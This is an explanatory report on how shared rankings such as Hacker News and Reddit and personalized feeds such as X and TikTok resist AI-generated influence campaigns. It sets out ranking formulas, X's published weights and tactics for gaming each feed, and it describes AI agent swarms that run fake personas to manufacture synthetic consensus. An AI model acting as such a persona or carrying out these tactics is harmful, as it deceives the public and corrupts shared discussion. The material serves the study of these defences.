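# Shared and Personalized Feeds: How Each Resists AI-Generated Influence Campaigns

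## What are shared and personalized feeds, and what does an influence campaign need from them?

A feed is the list of posts that a website or app shows its users. A shared feed, or shared ranking, is a single list shown to everyone. Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers owned by the start-up investor Y Combinator, shows the same thirty links to everyone who loads its front page at the same moment. *The Website I Forgot Died* (2026), a blog post praising the site, compares the page to a morning newspaper. Most large platforms, including TikTok, instead build a personalized feed for each user by predicting what that person will click on, watch or answer.

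A chronological feed falls between shared and personalized feeds. It shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The posts differ from user to user, but no algorithm chooses them by predicting what each user will like.

A feed's inventory is the pool of posts it may draw on. For the person with the cousin and the football club, that is the posts from three accounts, while on YouTube it is nearly every video on the site. Churn is the rate at which new posts replace old ones. Reddit is a site of topic communities called subreddits, and *What Is Reddit?* explains that if two posts there both have a score of 8, the one from half an hour ago sits above the one from an hour ago. An old post must therefore keep gaining votes to hold its place. The top ten posts may change within hours in a busy subreddit but stay the same for days in a quiet one.

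Reach is the number of feeds a post enters, exposure is the number of people who see it there, and engagement is the number who react. Suppose a birthday photo enters the feeds of 200 friends, 60 scroll far enough to see it, and nine press "like". Instagram reported a similar gap between reach and exposure in 2016, when users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The same essay reports that users engage with under 1% of recommended posts on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. Position matters on shared lists too. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), an audit of some 10,000 posts on Reddit's trending list r/popular, found much less activity on posts below rank 80 than above it. Weaker posts also tend to rank lower, so position may not explain the whole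 drop.

### Two choices behind one contrast

Platforms make two separate choices when they design a shared or personalized feed: whether everyone sees the same list, and which posts that list may draw on.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes three idealized models of how a platform selects the posts a user might see. In the subscription model, a post reaches only people who follow its author. In the network model, those followers can repost it, so it can spread from person to person far beyond the author's own audience. Twitter worked almost purely this way until it introduced a ranked feed in 2016. In the algorithmic model, whom a user follows hardly matters, and the platform shows each post to the people who seem likely to engage with it. Real platforms mix all three, but the large ones have moved toward the algorithmic model over two decades.

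A feed's inventory, the set of posts eligible to appear in it, is separate from the order in which those posts are ranked. The inventory of X's "Following" tab is posts from the accounts a user follows, and people often call such a feed chronological. But X now has its AI model Grok sort those same posts by predicted engagement, with time order as an option, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Launches Following Feed on X*.

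X says its main feed, "For You", mixes posts from accounts the user follows with out-of-network posts, meaning posts from accounts the user does not follow, and that one model ranks them all together. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (2026) notes that TikTok's feed begins with inferences from how long a person watches particular videos rather than from whom that person follows. Hacker News is at the shared end of the range. Its moderator Daniel Gackle, known there as dang, wrote in 2020 that its starting condition was "to be a single community that is the same for everybody". Subreddits fall in between, since each is a shared list but Reddit has thousands of them.

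| Feed | Same list for everyone? | Inventory | How a stranger's post gets in front of a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News front page | Yes | All submissions to the site | Readers vote it into the top thirty |
| A subreddit | Yes, within that community | Submissions to that community | Members vote it up and moderators let it stand |
| Following-only timeline | No | Posts and reposts from followed accounts | Someone the reader follows reposts it |
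| X's For You | No | Followed accounts plus out-of-network posts | A model predicts that the reader will engage |
| TikTok's For You | No | Nearly any public video | A model predicts that the reader will watch |

Hacker News shows every reader the same list and TikTok shows each reader a different one, but they have almost the same rules for inventory, the set of posts eligible to appear. On both, a stranger's post can compete with everyone else's. A following-only timeline is as individual as TikTok's feed, yet a stranger's post can enter it only with help from an account the reader already follows. So if a campaign fails on one site and succeeds on another, the cause may be a difference in inventory, in which case comparing only shared and personalized feeds would attribute the result to the wrong feature.

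Shared lists are also becoming rarer, for reasons that have little to do with manipulation. Reddit dropped r/all, its least filtered site-wide list, on April 2, 2026, as Nerdist's *REDDIT Officially Drops r/all from the Platform* (2026) reported. Chief executive Steve Huffman had already announced in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that new users would stop seeing r/popular. He objected that the list reflected the taste of Reddit's most active users and gave the false impression that Reddit has a single culture. Reddit's help pages still listed r/popular in November 2026, according to mythos.one.

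### Influence operations before and after generative AI

An influence operation is an organized attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and hired firms run them. When accounts work together while misleading others about who they are, platforms call this coordinated inauthentic behavior, and it is their usual reason for a takedown.

In 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization, employed people to pose as Americans on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) notes that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper does not call the operation a complete failure, because the agency also wanted to spread distrust, but it treats the results as a sign of how expensive hand-run accounts are and how slowly their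 operators can test and revise a message.

Traditional bot farms needed a lot of labor, and their repetitive patterns let platforms and researchers find them, an advantage that AI has eroded, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). A language model can write the same point a thousand ways, in most major languages, for almost nothing. It can also give each account its own biography and manner of speech, keep them consistent for months, and answer people who reply. Leaked documents suggest that commercial suppliers already sell much of this. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the Chinese company GoLaxy appeared to be using generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. On a podcast from Lawfare, a national-security publication, researchers who discussed the documents described a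 system that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas.

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keeps persistent identities and memory, pursues shared goals while varying tone and content, adapts in real time to engagement and replies, needs little human oversight and can work across platforms. Their main concern for public debate is synthetic consensus, a false impression of wide agreement that many accounts under one control produce. The agents plant a story in several unconnected communities, adapt the wording to each, and like one another's posts. A reader who meets the same view in a gardening group and a veterans' group assumes the two groups reached it independently. People rely on what their peers seem to think, and a crowd's judgment has little value unless its members judge separately.

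Schroeder and colleagues argue that these harms are more likely where recommenders reward coordinated messaging, and weaker where a platform's design reduces the pull of social proof. Their article is a policy argument and does not measure any actual swarm. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026), who studies influence operations at Georgetown University, writes that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but leaves open whether those campaigns move public opinion.

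### Five steps a campaign must pass

A synthetic campaign is an influence operation whose posts, images, comments or personas come largely from AI. Like a campaign run by hand, it must get accounts, post, reach people's feeds, convince people and avoid removal.

Sign-up checks, which are separate from the feed, determine how hard it is to get accounts, but the feed affects which accounts are useful to a campaign. On a voted list, a campaign wants many accounts that look unrelated, because it needs their votes. On a following-only timeline, it wants a few accounts with real audiences, which take time to build or money to buy. In a purely algorithmic feed, follower count doesn't matter and a new account is enough, although no real platform has a feed quite like this.

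AI has reduced the effort of posting more than that of any other step in a campaign. A site can make posting harder again by limiting media, posting frequency or new accounts, but these rules govern who may post what and don't depend on how the site orders its feed.

Feed design matters most when a campaign tries to reach people's feeds, because the two choices in the table almost entirely determine how it can do so. Depending on the feed, a campaign needs a burst of votes, promotion by a recommender, or a repost by someone with followers. The Soufan Center's briefing *War on Minds* (2026) lists manipulating recommendation algorithms, mass-producing content, and automating posts among the ways states and armed groups now use AI. Spreading a story through reposts doesn't require manipulating an algorithm. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix,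 2026), Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University explain how the Russian campaign Storm-1516 does this. The operators invent a story, place it online, and use social media influencers to spread it in communities inclined to believe it, until ordinary users repeat it unprompted.

The Clemson team followed 11 such stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, over a year and a half. The stories contained words that hardly anyone had used alongside his name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count them. In the week after each launch, on average about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy on X concerned the invented story. A count of this kind would also take in people who mocked or rebutted it, and it measures talk rather than exposure. (Analysts who compare whole operations use the Breakout Scale, which has six steps and starts with one community on one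 platform.)

Feed design only partly controls whether people believe a campaign's claims. Campaigns can fake consensus with visible vote totals and friendly replies, and a site can choose whether to display them. But some campaigns barely need to be believed. According to Linvill, Storm-1516 aims to change what people talk about, partly because policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion. People can also come to believe false claims through channels that no feed controls. In the 2026 US midterms, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

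Moderators and detection software do most of the work of removing posts, but the feed determines who gets the chance to object. On a shared page, skeptics see the same post as everyone else. On Hacker News, according to its moderator dang, a reader with at least 31 points of karma, a running score for contributions, can flag a story. Flags lower the story's rank, and enough of them close and hide it. A personalized feed may show the same story mainly to people who are likely to welcome it, so fewer of them will report it. Platforms can also demote a post without deleting it. In a simulation published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a 10% cut in the chance that each user sees a post left its reach almost unchanged, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The simulated network was highly simplified, so the exact numbers mean little, but a small change in ranking can apparently have much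 of the effect of removing a post.

### The claim for shared feeds, and its rival

The strong form of the claim is that sites with one shared ranking, slow turnover and text-only posting resist synthetic campaigns by design. With one ranking, a campaign cannot pick its readers, and whatever it promotes must face scrutiny from the whole site and compete for a few dozen places. Slow turnover opens fewer places each day and gives users more time to examine each post that gets one. Text-only posting keeps out generated pictures and video, but this part of the claim already looks the weakest, because text is what language models produce most cheaply.

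The rival explanation is that such sites are just small, narrow in topic and well moderated. Admirers of Hacker News tend to combine the two explanations. *Beyond the Front Page* (2025), a user's guide, attributes the site's quality to a disciplined front page and a tireless moderator. Gackle, who moderates the site, puts more weight on people than on software. In *The Lonely Work of Moderating Hacker News*, a 2019 New Yorker profile, he said that changing the software had not solved contentious political problems, and that repeated personal contact with individual users worked better, though slowly. He was talking about quarrels among real users, though, and personal contact cannot persuade a network of bots.

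Hacker News is larger and broader than the rival explanation assumes. dang put it at millions of users and 10,000 to 20,000 posts a day in 2020, and argued that its breadth makes it harder to run than a forum about Lego, where anyone can tell which posts belong. It is still tiny beside X or TikTok, and a campaign that wants to reach voters has little reason to go there, so its clean record could simply mean few attempts. The front page also doesn't keep out machine-written text. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf complains that stories about AI, or written by AI, dominate it almost every day.

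If Hacker News's design protects it, a copy of the page with ordinary moderators and a mass audience should still resist a determined campaign. If the rival explanation is right, that copy should fail, and a personalized feed with an equally narrow subject and equally attentive moderators should do about as well as Hacker News.

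## How does a shared ranking decide what everyone sees, and how is it gamed?

Hacker News is the easiest shared ranking to examine, because a version of its code is public and an outsider has checked that code against the live site. In November 2013 the blogger Ken Shirriff fetched the top 60 stories every minute for several days. As Shirriff (2013) explains in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, he calculated a score for each story from its votes and age, then compared the order his scores gave with the order on the page. The formula was:

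score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Subtracting one removes the submitter's own vote, so a story that nobody else votes for scores zero. The power of 0.8 makes each extra vote count a little less, so ten times the votes gives only about six times the score. Adding two hours to the age stops a story from getting an enormous score in its first minutes. The power of 1.8, called gravity in the code, lowers a story's score as it gets older. Some stories also have a penalty, a number below 1 that shrinks the score.

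Because age is raised to a higher power than votes, no story can keep a high rank forever. If a story collected votes at a steady rate, its score would peak after roughly 1.6 hours and then fall, even as votes kept coming. Shirriff found that real stories peak sooner because most of their votes arrive in the first hour or two.

Most stories sat where the formula put them. The exceptions sat well below their expected place, which suggests hidden penalties on particular stories rather than a mistake in the formula. These observations cover only one week in 2013, and the site's operators can change the constants, and even the algorithm, while the server is running, according to *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009), an earlier post on the same blog. Hacker News's own FAQ confirms only that the software divides points by a power of the time since submission, and that other factors then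 change the result so much that nobody can work out a story's rank from votes and time alone. The arithmetic below therefore illustrates how such a ranking behaves, but today's exact numbers may differ.

### Why a few early votes go so far

A story with 5 votes after half an hour scores 4^0.8 / 2.5^1.8, or about 0.58. A story with 200 votes after 12 hours scores 199^0.8 / 14^1.8, or about 0.60. The two would appear next to each other on the page. The table shows how many votes a story without penalties needs to score 0.6 at different ages.

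| Age of story | Votes needed for a score of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 |
| 1 hour | 7 |
| 3 hours | 21 |
| 6 hours | 58 |
| 12 hours | 201 |
| 24 hours | about 800 |

A score of 0.6 was enough for a good position in 2013. Shirriff published the scores from one Saturday morning that November, when the top story had 2.80 and the eleventh had 0.45. Five votes in half an hour would have put a new story in about tenth place, and 30 would have put it first. A story would probably need more votes on a weekday today, but votes would still count most when a story is new and few people have seen it.

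The boost from a burst of votes doesn't last, however. If the story with 5 votes gets no more, its score halves in about 70 minutes. Whoever arranged the burst must keep supplying votes or hope that ordinary readers start voting for the story.

The way the site updated its list made a burst of votes slightly more valuable. To save computing time, the software recalculated a story's position only when somebody voted for it or when a random check, run every 30 seconds on one of the top 50 stories, happened to pick it. A story that had stopped getting votes waited 25 minutes on average for a random check, and could keep a position it no longer deserved until then.

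Decay determines how long a post stays on a list, and the number of places determines how many posts can be there at once. Together they set how many new posts the list takes in each day. If a list has 100 places and posts stay for six hours on average, each place opens four times a day and the list takes in 400 posts a day. Reddit's r/popular ran at about this rate. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* recorded its top 100 every two minutes for 11 months from March 2022 and counted 134,661 different posts, a little over 400 a day. The average post in the sample stayed for 6.1 hours. The Hacker News front page, which has 30 places, would take in about 120 stories a day if they stayed equally long.

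### Do votes attract more votes?

A few early votes would matter less if readers then judged each story for themselves. Several experiments have tested whether they do.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where about 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight copies of the site, each showing how often its own earlier visitors had downloaded each song. All eight copies started with the same songs and no downloads, so they could differ only through chance and through visitors following one another.

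The hits were bigger in the copies with download counts than among visitors who saw none, and each copy had different hits. The song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one copy and 40th in another. Both effects grew when the researchers replaced a grid of songs with a single column sorted by downloads, the layout closest to a voted front page. Still, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

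In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up study more relevant to campaigns that use fake votes, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the popularity counts so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered.

People choosing free music may behave differently from people judging arguments. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a working news site where users rate each other's comments. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one fake upvote, one fake downvote or nothing. The first person to see a comment with a fake upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. The researchers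 found that readers followed the crowd in politics, business, and culture and society, but could not detect this in information technology or general news. This gives some support to the idea that Hacker News resists manipulation partly because of its subject, since readers would be easier to sway about politics than about databases.

On Reddit the effect was smaller. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2017) gave new posts a single random vote up or down. An upvote raised a post's final score by about 11% on average and made it about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points. A downvote lowered the final score by about 5%. Comments did not benefit from a fake upvote. A real campaign would use more than one vote, and these experiments don't show whether the effect grows in proportion to the number of votes.

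The experience of Hacker News users suggests that luck plays a large part in whether a submission gets early attention. In 2021 a reader pointed out that a project called Yayagram had been submitted nearly a dozen times before anyone paid attention. It then rose to first place. The project may not have changed between attempts, so a campaign that can submit many different stories has many chances to get lucky.

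### What keeps a post at the top of Reddit

The audit of r/popular, a large shared list, used each post's recent history to predict whether it would still be in the top 50 two minutes later. Doubling the number of votes in the previous ten minutes was associated with 161% higher odds of staying, doubling the total number of comments with 92% higher odds, and doubling the post's age with 39% lower odds.

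Doubling a post's total score was also associated with 48% lower odds. The researchers could not explain this and suspect that an unmeasured factor is responsible. Their models account for only about a quarter of the variation, and the data are observational, so the results do not establish Reddit's formula. Even so, recent activity appears to matter far more than accumulated approval, which would favor a group that can concentrate its votes and comments in a short period.

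Hostile discussion did not push posts off the list either. Doubling the share of comments that were toxic or had been removed, presumably by moderators, was associated with 3% higher odds of staying in the top 50 and 17% higher odds of staying in the top 10. A campaign that fills a thread with angry replies may therefore help the post it is attacking.

Position also affects attention when the posts are held constant. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of r/popular with ten posts each and asked them to pick one to three posts they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the posts so that each appeared at different ranks for different people but kept the same neighbors. They hid the vote and comment counts for some participants.

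Moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 lowered its odds of being chosen by about 40%. If one person in four would have picked it at the top, about one in six would pick it at the lower ranks. Participants rarely named position as a reason for their choice. Rank did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. Hiding the vote counts changed neither their choices nor their ratings.

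This last result weakens one worry about fake votes, since a campaign that buys votes to climb the list seems to gain attention but not credibility. But every post in the screenshots had already reached r/popular, so all of them had plenty of votes, and the difference between 20,000 and 40,000 may mean little. The difference between 1 and 10 on a list of new posts, where a campaign would begin, could matter more, as the comment experiment suggests. Chan and colleagues also used still images, so one person's choice could not raise a post for the next person. On a live site it would, and the advantage of a high position would build up.

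### Defenses on Hacker News

The formula alone is easy to game, since a handful of accounts could vote a new story onto the front page. Hacker News relies on penalties applied to the score afterwards. Shirriff estimated that, at any given time, about 20% of the stories on the front page and 38% of those on the second page carried a penalty. A penalty of 0.4 has the effect of counting each vote as 0.3 of a vote, and a harsher penalty of 0.1 counts each vote as 0.05.

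Some penalties in 2013 depended on the source. Stories from many sites, including GitHub, YouTube, The Guardian, Reddit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, automatically lost between a fifth and three quarters of their score. A reader suggested that this was because many people submit the same link from a popular site at once, and their submissions turn into votes the story hasn't earned. In 2021 dang confirmed that the site still ranked stories from most big media outlets lower by default.

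Another Hacker News penalty targets arguments. Once a story had at least 40 comments and more comments than votes, the software multiplied its score by the ratio of votes to comments. That ratio was squared in the published code and possibly cubed on the live site. One story fell from 5th place to 22nd when it received its 40th comment. On Reddit's r/popular, comments seem to help keep a post up. Synthetic personas arguing under their own campaign's post would therefore tend to raise it on r/popular and lower it on Hacker News.

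#### Voting rings

A voting ring is a group of accounts that vote together to lift a post. Hacker News forbids even asking friends for votes, and it penalizes or bans the stories, accounts and websites involved. Its anti-abuse software discards some votes and lowers the rank of stories that seem to have benefited from a ring. Hacker News keeps its methods for detecting rings secret.

The ring detector's operators think it may make mistakes. Shirriff's own article about the ranking reached the front page in 2013 and within minutes received a penalty of 0.2, which made seven or eight votes count as one. The article would have been in fifth place without the penalty, but it never returned to the top 30. Shirriff later heard that the ring detector had triggered by mistake.

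A more public case came in March 2026, when a user called freddykruger submitted *Delve – Fake Compliance as a Service*, an article accusing the start-up Delve of selling sham security audits. The story did not reach the front page, and because Delve had ties to Y Combinator, the site's owner, several readers suspected the site of protecting its owner's investment. After looking into it, dang wrote that no moderator had touched the story and that both submissions had set off the ring detector. The moderators removed the penalty, merged the two discussions and put the merged discussion on the front page about a day after the first submission.

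dang wrote, "Whether there was a voting ring or not, I don't know", though some retellings say he admitted the detector was wrong. A reader suggested an innocent explanation, that people trying to submit the same link had been redirected to the existing post and had voted for it. dang rejected this because only 10% of the votes had come from resubmissions. He restored the story because of a long-standing rule that moderators interfere less when Y Combinator or one of its companies is involved. An equally good story about an unconnected company might have stayed buried unless someone had written to the moderators.

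Nobody outside the site knows how many rings the detector catches or misses, but it clearly affects many posts. When a blogger argued in 2014 that the ranking punished stories about social issues, an apparent moderator replying in the discussion of *Hacker News metrics (first rough approach)* attributed the pattern mostly to user flags and the ring detector.

Generative AI probably helps a voting ring less than it helps other parts of a campaign. Convincing personas may get past a human moderator who reads their comments, but the accounts still have to vote for the same stories, and the site's operators can see those votes. Coordinated voting can be much harder to hide than the authorship of comments.

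#### Flags

Readers cannot vote a story down on Hacker News, so flagging is their only way to push against it. A campaign can also use flags to suppress a story it dislikes. Early in 2026, dang responded to suspicion of such campaigns by checking every account that had flagged a particular political story. He found about half a dozen that seemed to flag for purely political reasons, a small fraction of the total. The others had also flagged things like a beginner's guide to werewolf romance, which suggests they were trying to keep the site on topic.

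He added that the accounts flagging political stories are nearly always established ones, and that the moderators usually take away flagging rights from accounts that flag only political stories and always on the same side. These are the site's own findings, and accounts that a patient operator had built up with ordinary habits would look established too. If flags kill a story unfairly, users with enough karma can vouch for it, and the site restores it when enough of them do.

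#### The second-chance pool

Most defenses push stories down, but the second-chance pool lifts overlooked ones. The pool started in late 2014, and dang described it in *Show HN: Second-Chance Pool* in 2021. Moderators and a few trusted reviewers search old submissions for stories that deserved more attention. Software picks from their choices at random and places them low on the front page, which gives each story what dang had earlier called "a few minutes of attention". A story then drops off unless readers vote for it.

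When a reader asked how much of the front page came from the pool and from a similar list of invited reposts, dang counted 9 of the 30 stories there at the time. Those stories were on the page because somebody had picked them, rather than because of a run of early votes. A campaign cannot use votes to get a story onto the page this way, because a person must first find it interesting.

The site once tried to do without that judgment by mixing randomly chosen new stories into the front page, and readers were furious at the poor quality. dang also reported that whenever the site opened one of these mechanisms to the whole community, people flooded it to promote their own work. He thought the site could only get so good, because the better it gets, the more people want to manipulate it.

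### Turning the defenses against a story

Each of these protections can also hold down an honest post. A group of accounts could flag a story, add comments until the penalty for arguments applies, or vote for a rival's story in such an obvious pattern that the ring detector penalizes the rival. *I almost got banned from Hacker News* describes how Geerling came close to a ban in 2022, apparently over suspicious votes on his posts that he could not explain. Nobody has shown that an enemy arranged the votes, but the episode shows that an author can be penalized for votes other people cast.

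Hiding a true story may suit some campaigns better than spreading a false one. A site defends against artificially promoted posts by making posts easy to push down, which creates some risk that true stories will be suppressed. Hacker News manages that risk by having moderators who can reverse the software's decisions, but the Delve story came back only because readers complained loudly enough for a moderator to look.

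An operator can also spread a campaign's message without a voting ring, by putting it in an article that programmers enjoy and vote for honestly. Flags and moderators may still catch the article, but defenses against vote manipulation would not, because the votes are genuine. With a language model, an operator can try many such articles.

### Digg's relaunch

Digg's defenses against vote manipulation failed. Kevin Rose founded it in 2004 as a site where users vote on links. According to 9to5Mac, the original site declined because of an unpopular redesign, competition from Facebook and widespread manipulation. Rose and the Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian revived it, with a closed beta in late 2025 and an open one in early 2026. The company expected bots, and 9to5Mac reported that it planned to verify users through several signals of trust.

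Digg closed its open beta in March 2026, after about two months. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote that within hours of the launch, spammers had noticed that Google still ranked pages linked from Digg highly. Automated accounts and AI agents followed. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell concluded that the company could no longer trust the site's votes, comments and engagement.

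Mezzell's letter supports the press reports that blamed bots, but he also wrote that people were too attached to their communities elsewhere to move to a new one. The two problems would have made each other worse, because each fake vote counts for more on a new site with few real voters, and a page full of spam gives real people little reason to stay. A company explaining its failure also has some reason to stress an outside threat. Mezzell did not say what share of votes were fake or how many bot posts reached the top of a list.

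The attackers wanted search traffic rather than political influence, but their methods would work equally well for an influence operation, which also needs accounts that look real and votes that look independent. Digg is therefore evidence that a voted list does not protect a site by itself. Hacker News uses the same basic mechanism, but it had almost two decades to gather honest voters and tune its penalties before cheap AI agents arrived.

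Digg's next version no longer started from open voting. In May 2026 the company launched an AI news site that collects material from about 1,000 researchers, founders, investors and journalists on X, as Trend Hunter reported in *Digg Introduced Their Di.gg AI Focused News Aggregator* (2026). An unknown account could no longer get a post in front of readers by collecting votes, and would have to get the attention of someone on the list.

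## How does a personalized feed find an audience for unknown accounts, and how is it gamed?

On a personalized feed, an unknown account can find an audience if the platform's model predicts that particular users will react to its post, even without votes from the site as a whole. X has published more about how it makes these predictions than any other large platform, so its For You feed is the easiest to follow step by step.

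For a long time, X disclosed little about its algorithm. Its 2023 release left out parts of the system, and according to Social Media Today, the company never updated it despite Elon Musk's promises. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers were also unimpressed by a January 2026 release. On August 13, 2026, X published its ranking weights, its visibility filters and the code that trains its ranking model, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site.

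The numbers below come from Antipov and from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through whose writer used AI to help read the August code. The two agree on the main weights. X may have changed some of them since then. On October 20, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two changes to the recommendations.

### From millions of posts to thirty-five

When a user opens the For You feed, X gathers posts from two main sources. A system called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and fetches those from accounts the user follows. A model called Phoenix searches the rest of the platform. As X describes it, one part of Phoenix turns the user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for every post. The software multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. A high total means the post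 resembles things this user tends to engage with, and a post can get one even if the user doesn't follow its author.

This produces a few thousand candidates. X removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts that contain muted words or come from blocked accounts.

Phoenix then makes about sixty predictions for each remaining post. It estimates how likely this user is to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, follow its author or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. X multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds the results:

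score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights in X's released code multiply the chance that a particular viewer will do something, such as like or report a post, not the number of people who have already done it. After the release, people divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct this. The weight for reports is large because the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than the chance of a like.

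X then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. If an author has several posts among the candidates, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44%, and later ones at least 25%. Another step moves similar posts apart. Fifty posts remain after ranking, and X shows up to 35 of them after a last check for spam and other violations.

### Two users and one false claim

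Suppose Ana keeps dairy cows and Ben teaches in a city. A new account that neither follows posts a false claim that a planned law will close small dairies. The post competes with a storm warning from a forecaster they both follow. The table uses invented probabilities and X's weights, and it leaves out the other fifty-odd predictions.

| | Ana: false claim | Ana: storm warning | Ben: false claim | Ben: storm warning |
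|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| Chance of a reply | 4% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of copying the link | 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of a report | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Weighted sum | 0.43 | 0.16 | −0.11 | 0.24 |
| After the 0.75 multiplier for strangers | 0.32 | 0.16 | below zero | 0.24 |

For Ana, the false claim gets 0.05 from likes, 0.20 from replies and 0.20 from copied links, and loses about 0.02 for the chance that she reports it. Even after the discount for strangers, it ranks above the storm warning. Ben is ten times as likely as Ana to report the claim, which makes its score for him negative. X squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive score, so Ben will almost certainly never see the claim.

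If Ben likes to argue and has a 10% chance of replying instead of 2%, the claim scores 0.22 for him, just behind the storm warning. A reply carries the same weight whether it is grateful or furious. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found this pattern on the real site. X's feed put engagement first and showed people more of what they hate, especially people who called themselves Democrats, though the researchers could not say exactly why. X is therefore more likely to show a campaign's posts to combative skeptics than to quiet ones.

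### How a post gets past its first viewers

A new post has little history for a model to learn from, so platforms such as Instagram try it out on a few people first. Instagram's recommendations used to depend mainly on how an account's own followers reacted, which gave the largest accounts the most reach, according to Instagram's *Helping Creators Find New Audiences*. Now Instagram shows each eligible short video, or reel, to a small audience that it expects to enjoy the video, whether or not those people follow the account. The reels that do best go to a slightly larger audience, and the process repeats. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has compared this to an "audition", though Pitch's *How Instagram ranks posts* notes that he meant the word as a simplification.

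X helps small accounts differently. It may lift a post to around the 15th or 16th place in a user's feed if the post is less than a day old and has fewer than 1,000 views, and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. X lifts one such post at a time, and Antipov notes that some of the settings depend on the user's experimental group.

TikTok predicts whether a user will like, share, finish or skip each video that has passed its moderation checks. It ranks the videos by those predictions and replaces some if too many in a row are similar, such as videos that use the same sound. If two users have engaged with the same two videos and one of them engages with a third, TikTok may recommend the third to the other. TikTok (2023) says that watching a long video to the end counts for much more than being in the same country as its creator, and that neither an account's follower count nor its past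 hits directly affect recommendations. Outsiders can't check these descriptions against code because TikTok and Instagram, unlike X, haven't published theirs.

### What a campaign gains

A campaign can reach people before it has any followers. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) describes a cooking account, @pov_husband, that started in April 2024 with no followers and had more than two million within a year, after 1.2 billion views. Instagram picked this account because it did unusually well, but an influence operation could try to build a large audience for a new persona the same way, without first buying or stealing an established account.

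A campaign loses little when a post fails, so it can make many attempts. Suppose one video in 500 gets past the early rounds and reaches a large audience. An operator who makes 20 videos by hand has about a 4% chance of at least one success, while one who generates 1,000 has about an 86% chance. These figures assume that the videos succeed or fail independently, so they overstate the operator's chances if a thousand versions of a dull message all fail together. But the operator can also learn from failures, using tools that Instagram built for ordinary creators and that work equally well for testing propaganda. Instagram tells creators what share of viewers were still watching after three seconds, and its trial reels let an account test a video on non-followers before deciding whether to show it to followers.

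The recommender also does the targeting. The operator in the example doesn't need to know that Ana exists or that she keeps cows. It can post one version of the claim about dairies, one about village schools and one about fuel prices, and the platform will find people who respond to each.

A campaign can exploit X's adjustments by spreading its posts across many accounts and varying the wording. Each further post from the same author scores lower, so ten accounts with one post each will do better than one account with ten posts. X also separates similar posts, which means ten differently worded versions will do better than ten copies. Language models make both tactics easy.

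### What a campaign loses

Fake engagement helps a campaign less on a personalized feed than on a voted list. If 1,000 fake accounts vote for a story on Hacker News and the ring detector misses them, the story goes to the top for everybody. On X, the score depends on what each viewer is likely to do, so 1,000 fake likes help only if they change the predictions for real people. Antipov reports that, according to comments in X's code, a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person reacting. Those comments concern mass reporting, but the model learns from likes in much the same way. If fake accounts have engaged mostly with each other, few real users resemble them, and X may recommend the campaign's posts mostly to the campaign's own accounts.

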